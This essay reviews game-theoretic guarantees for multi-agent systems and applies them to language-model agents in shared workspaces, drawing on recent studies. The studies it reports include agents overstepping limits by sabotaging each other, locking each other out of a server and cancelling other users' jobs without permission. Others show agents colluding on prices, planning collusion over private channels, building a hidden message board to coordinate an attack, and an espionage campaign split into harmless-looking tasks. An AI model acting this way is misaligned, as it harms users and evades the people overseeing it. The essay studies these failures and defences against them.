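McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, developed a way for one agent to learn strategies like this in stochastic games. The agent has to keep the difference between the two payoffs at zero in the long run. The method turns this into a condition on neighbouring steps, using a function ψ that works like a record of debts. Ignoring discounting, the condition for a repeated game is

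$$r_X(x,y)-r_Y(x,y)=\psi(x)-\mathbb{E}[\psi(x')]$$

where x and y are the two agents' current actions and x′ is the enforcing agent's next action. If this holds for every pair of actions, the terms on the right cancel over time, leaving only the first and last.

For tit-for-tat, ψ can be 0 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If tit-for-tat cooperates and the other agent defects, the difference is −5. Tit-for-tat defects next, so the right side is 0 − 5 = −5. If tit-for-tat defects and the other agent cooperates, both sides are 5. If the two actions match, both sides are 0.

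McAvoy and colleagues train neural networks for the strategy and for ψ to minimize violations of the condition. After the agent trained against 100 random opponents in the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs that any opponent could bring about lay close to a line from mutual defection (1 each) to mutual cooperation (3 each). The method also worked when several steps without rewards separated the rounds. Selfish learners didn't always learn to cooperate, even after the enforcing agent had made cooperation worthwhile for them.

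The examples have few states and two agents in comparable positions. The method also relies on the other agent wanting more for itself. A spiteful opponent can defect forever and hold both agents to a payoff of 1. In other games, equal payoffs could be much worse than the guarantee. One of Crandall's algorithms, which uses a different method and tries only to keep the payoffs equal, came second of ten in the prisoner's dilemma but last in the electricity game.

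### Following common rules

A social law restricts what every agent may do, like a rule to drive on the left. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues) gives an example with two robots at opposite corners of a two-by-two grid. Each earns 1 for reaching the other's corner, but if they meet on the same square, both end with 0. Without a law, neither can guarantee more than 0. If a law allows both to move only clockwise, they never meet, and each earns 1.

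The law also makes planning easier, because each agent can plan as if it were alone, assuming the others stay at their default behaviour, such as standing still. Let Eᵢ be what agent i expects to earn under that assumption. The system is α-robust if every agent gets at least αEᵢ when all the agents follow these plans.

To calculate α, Fernandez and colleagues first find every action that is optimal for each agent planning alone. They then let an imaginary adversary choose among those actions for all the agents, so as to hurt agent i as much as possible. If agent i still gets Fᵢ, then

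$$\alpha=\min_i \frac{F_i}{E_i}$$

Without the law, each robot has two equally short routes, and both may choose the same middle square. The adversary can make them collide, so Fᵢ is 0 even though neither robot is trying to cause harm. With the law, α is 1. This is still a worst case, but only over agents who obey the law and plan well.

A strict law can do more harm than good. A law's value to an agent is αEᵢ, so a law with α = 0.7 and Eᵢ = 10 is better than one with α = 1 and Eᵢ = 4. In larger grids, Fernandez and colleagues tested a rule that robots must move slowly, which stops them from slipping. The rule helped robots passing in opposite lanes when fast moves were unreliable, but didn't help when fast moves always worked. When robots swapped corners clockwise, it helped on short grids but hurt on long ones.

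### Choosing what to assume

Each approach needs something different from the other agents:

| Approach | Must their goals be known? | Is repeated contact necessary? | Does it hold if they collude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | No | No | Yes |
| Equilibrium | Yes | No | Not in general |
| Threats of punishment | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| Safe exploitation | No | Yes | Yes, if the guarantee treats them as one opponent |
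| Enforced equal payoffs | Yes, and they must seek their own gain | Yes | Tested only with one other agent |
| Social law | Yes, and they must obey | No | Only if they still obey |

The damage from a single failure matters as much as any of these conditions. If an agent that hunts the stag alone loses 100 instead of getting 0, its partner has to join in more than 99% of the time to make the stag worthwhile. To be 95% confident of that, the agent would need to see more than 300 hunts in a row without a failure, even assuming its partner's behaviour never changed. A partner that planned to betray it later could produce the same record.

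A coalition can also make different assumptions about different risks. The pharmacy's pair could use a shield to prevent collisions whatever the kitchen's robot does, and rely on that robot taking turns to save time. If it stops giving way, the medicines arrive late, but the robots don't collide.

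## What does this say about the AI agents now working side by side?

Most agents in the earlier experiments had learned a single game. Many AI agents people use today are language models, which read and write text and can operate tools such as calendars and code repositories. Agents that serve different people now share workspaces. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gives the example of a delivery service where several people's agents can add dishes to one group order.

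### Safe alone, harmful together

Developers mostly test AI agents one at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that such tests miss some dangers. Agents that each serve their own user faithfully can still clash if the users' interests differ, and a group may be able to do harm that no member could do alone. According to *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), existing tools for constraining agents also act on a single turn or a single agent and don't certify a system made of several.

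In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other instances of Claude carried out. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, uses the case to show that a group of agents can lack the safety properties of its members.

Teams of agents can also be less safe than single agents when there is no attacker. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) compared the two on two software projects and ten consulting proposals. Much of the difference in safety came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system for safety problems, and more likely to ignore or explain away the problems they came across. Letting the agents criticise each other's work didn't reliably help, but making one of them responsible for safety did.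 The gap between teams and single agents wasn't consistently smaller for more capable models.

Testing the whole team is therefore better than testing its members separately, but a test with friendly partners still doesn't show how much harm a coalition could do. The agents that could form one may not have tried to do harm during the test, and the other agents may do much worse against a coalition working to make them fail, as the Go programs did against opponents trained to beat them.

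Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups into three kinds, and a different part of the theory bears on each:

| Failure | What happens | Relevant theory |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | The gap between what a merged coalition and separate agents can achieve |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Equilibria, threats and each side's guarantee |
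| Collusion | Agents cooperate where they shouldn't | What a coalition can guarantee, and what it gains by breaking a wider agreement |

### Groups that know the answer and miss it

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test of miscoordination. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two properties to buy, and then voted. The facts all four shared favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual members showed that the other was better. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups using Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, but groups using the other models did so in only 17% to 36%.

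These agents had a common goal and a way to talk, so they had what the team in the matching game lacked. But they still failed to share the decisive facts or to act on them. Treating a coalition as one agent hides this kind of loss, because that single agent knows everything its members know.

### Three agents on one server

To study conflict, Anthropic gave three instances of the same model access to a program on a shared server. It told each instance to rewrite the program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

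With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and tried to shut each other out of the server. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent locked the others out before relenting. Some groups of Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set them.

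Only one language could be adopted, and each agent had enough control of the server to undo the others' work. No agent could guarantee that its version would last unless it locked the others out first, so even one that would have preferred a truce had a reason to do so early. From the start, they could all have reached a better outcome by stopping to ask a person which language to use.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

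Agents with different goals can also fail without fighting. Paliskara and colleagues compared a single agent serving several users with a team that had one agent per user. They tested five models in 77 scenarios across four environments. In one environment, four to sixteen researchers had more work than their shared computing budget could cover.

The table gives results for two Claude models when team members could message each other. For the computing budget and the queue of code changes, the figures are percentages of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

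| What the users share | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue of code changes | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Queue of code changes | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic calendar | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth environment, groups ordered food or booked trips, and one user made a particular request. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did.

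The teams failed for different reasons. When agents shared a computing budget, many did nothing. In teams of four Sonnet 5 agents, 66% took some action, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually had a higher total score. A coalition's total score can therefore rise while some members lose work without their consent.

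When Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic's agents clear instructions to insist on same-day appointments for urgent patients and to act on information from relatives, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. In theory, one agent that controls everything can always do at least as well as a team, because it could copy what the team does. The single agent's score therefore reflects how well that model performed, and shouldn't be taken as the most a merged coalition could achieve.

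### Agents that keep prices high

Anthropic also ran markets in which three to eight agents sold the same product and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without one still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed everyone's prices. Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs, so it is hard to tell how reliably this happens.

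A price cartel doesn't need private randomness, because its members don't have to surprise anyone. They only need to see each other's prices so that they notice when one of them undercuts the rest, and the public board was enough for that.

Much simpler programs can keep prices high without sending any messages. In a 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues had two Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms. Without being told to cooperate, the programs learned to charge well above the one-round equilibrium price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and then both returned to the old level. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish cheating. *Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025) describes such markets as stochastic games in which past prices are the state.

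In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. On a scale where 0 is the one-round equilibrium price and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge, the pairs averaged 0.67. The researchers then froze the programs and calculated the best counter-strategy to each. The calculation is exact because 15 possible prices per firm give only 225 states.

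Undercutting for one period lost money in 92% of the pairs, as the punishment theory predicts. But the best counter-strategy raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average, and in all but one pair, at least one program could have gained by deviating. The programs also "punished" partners for raising their prices, though a cartel would welcome higher prices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different pairs, the average on the same scale fell to 0.13.

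Prices stayed high because neither program had discovered the profitable deviations. These high prices weren't even a Nash equilibrium, so anyone trying to predict collusion from theory would have missed them by looking only for agreements that no agent or group would want to break.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that newer algorithms can reach high prices within about 50,000 periods, compared with about a million in the older experiments. If prices change every hour, that is about six years instead of more than a century. In 36% of Frick's simulations, undercutting for one period was unprofitable. But that was also true for most of the Q-learning pairs, so a longer deviation might still have been profitable.

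Other results suggest that punishment isn't necessary. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler pricing methods can also keep prices high without threats. However, most experiments give every seller the same learning settings, and Grondin and colleagues found that when the settings differ, it is harder for all the sellers to make unusually high profits.

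### Private channels inside a team

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion in teams whose members should all be working towards one goal, such as transferring patients between hospitals or dividing up software tasks. After each task, they calculated how much more each agent could have gained by changing only its own action. If this amount, called regret, was lower for a coalition's members than for the other agents, the coalition had an advantage.

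In the main experiment, two agents got a private channel but no instruction to collude. Their advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested. This is weak evidence, since tossing a coin for each model would give 11 or more heads about a third of the time. When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their own joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models. Coin tosses would give 15 or more heads about 1% of the time.

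The agents weren't always good at colluding. Some planned in their messages to collude but then chose ordinary actions. In other tests, coalition members tried to persuade the rest of the team to leave them the best work, but then chose the same task as each other and did worse than if they hadn't tried. A harmful coalition can miscoordinate like any other team, so its failures in a test may be weak evidence of what a better organised coalition could do with the same access.

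### How well the theory fits

None of these experiments calculates a coalition's guarantee. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso come closest, but they find one program's best reply to a partner whose strategy they know. Nakamura and colleagues hold the other agents' actions fixed when they measure regret, whereas a guarantee must hold even if those agents respond in the most damaging way. Their tasks have finite lists of actions and known rewards, so a computer could find a coalition's guarantee in small versions of them. That would show how much a coalition could secure in the task, but the language models might achieve far less.

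Language-model agents in an open workspace have no such list of actions. If a model builds its messages from 100,000 possible pieces of text, it can write 10⁵⁰⁰ messages 100 pieces long. The state is just as unmanageable because it includes everything in each agent's memory, and each agent sees only part of it. Even in far simpler games, no algorithm can determine in every case what a coalition can achieve when its members have partial views and unlimited memory.

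Designers can make the problem smaller by grouping actions. For a shared computing budget, it may be enough to model starting a job, cancelling one and doing nothing. But such a list may leave out something important. Anderson describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a security test, turned part of a shared system into a hidden message board and coordinated an attack on another company, Hugging Face. A model of that test without a channel between the agents would have left out the most important fact, that they could communicate.

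The incident also shows that designers may not know in advance which agents will form a coalition. Nakamura and colleagues chose the members, while OpenAI's agents seem to have looked for others mainly when they got stuck. Designers can rarely check every possible coalition, but they don't always need to. If a group can guarantee a certain amount of harm, a larger group that contains it can guarantee at least as much, because the smaller group's guarantee already holds whatever the extra members do. Designers can therefore start with the largest coalition they consider plausible, such as all the agents built on one model.

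### Copies of the same model

Copies of a model often make the same choice without arranging it. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branches of a shared project the same name. In another, agents overloaded a job queue because they all tried to get their own jobs through in the same way. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

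In pricing, this similarity can work like an agreement. Cao and Hu, cited in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), show that sellers using a shared AI model can end up with high prices because their prices are correlated. Some models may also favour instances of their own model family. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) found that two of five models showed more consideration for these instances than for others.

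None of this shows that copies can deliberately carry out a harmful plan without a communication channel, so the claim that they could is an inference. A copy that asks what it would do in another copy's place may get the right answer, so both may settle on the same plan. But a common plan doesn't give them a private coin, because an opponent with access to the same model may be able to predict the plan unless the copies base it on a secret the opponent hasn't seen.

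Copies can also fail together without planning to. Suppose an agent misses 5% of dangerous requests, and a second agent that checks its work also misses 5%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.25% of dangerous requests. But if the second agent is a copy that makes the same mistakes, both miss 5%, because the copy catches nothing the first agent missed. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring an agent with a different model, ideally one from a different family.

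### Permissions before bounds

Nobody can list everything these agents might do, so there is a good case for prioritizing institutions, identity and permissions over game-theoretic bounds. Anthropic points out that people cope with unreliable strangers largely through reputations, courts and peer review, and that agents don't yet have equivalents. On this view, the trouble on the shared server came from giving three agents full control of the same program, and calculating what each could guarantee would have added little.

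The experiments give this view some support. In the group orders that Paliskara and colleagues studied, the relevant request had almost always been sent by the time an agent placed the order, but that agent often hadn't read it. When the researchers reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in unchanged reruns. Putting one agent in charge of placing the order made almost no difference here, although a team leader had helped greatly with the computing budget. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that a shared workspace may have no leader.

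The theory also covers permissions, because they determine which actions each agent has. Taking actions away from a coalition can lower its guarantee but never raise it, and the opposite is true of taking actions away from everyone else.

In one of the budget scenarios, four users' jobs needed 288 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process), but the budget was 100 million. If any agent can cancel any job, two users who form a coalition are guaranteed nothing, because the other two can cancel everything they start. If the system instead reserves 25 million tokens for each user and lets agents cancel only their own users' jobs, any pair can guarantee itself 50 million tokens, and a single user is sure of 25 million even if the other three collude. These guarantees hold without anyone having to predict who will collude or solve Shapley's equation.

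This protection holds tokens for users whose work can wait, even when another user's work is urgent, unless the users agree to a trade. It also depends on verifying users' identities, because someone who can register under four names gets four reserves.

Some agents' permissions matter much more than others'. In the hospital task that Nakamura and colleagues designed, one agent controlled shared supplies. Coalitions that included it usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of ordinary departments often couldn't. When the researchers told coalitions to harm the hospitals even at their own expense, those with the supply agent raised the overall loss to between 0.16 and 0.30, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 for normal teams. Departments without it raised the loss to between 0.07 and 0.20, depending on the model. Requiring a second, independent agent to approve the supply agent's decisions would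 make it less useful to a coalition. Removing its powers entirely would also stop the hospitals from sharing supplies.

Limits on communication can help too. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel significantly reduced collusion, as did checking agents' claims against shared records. But a coalition may find another channel, as OpenAI's agents did, or coordinate using public information, as Anthropic's sellers did. A limit on actions doesn't depend on finding every channel. If the system blocks an agent from canceling other users' jobs, coordinating with other agents won't get around that limit unless the agent can change the system's rules.
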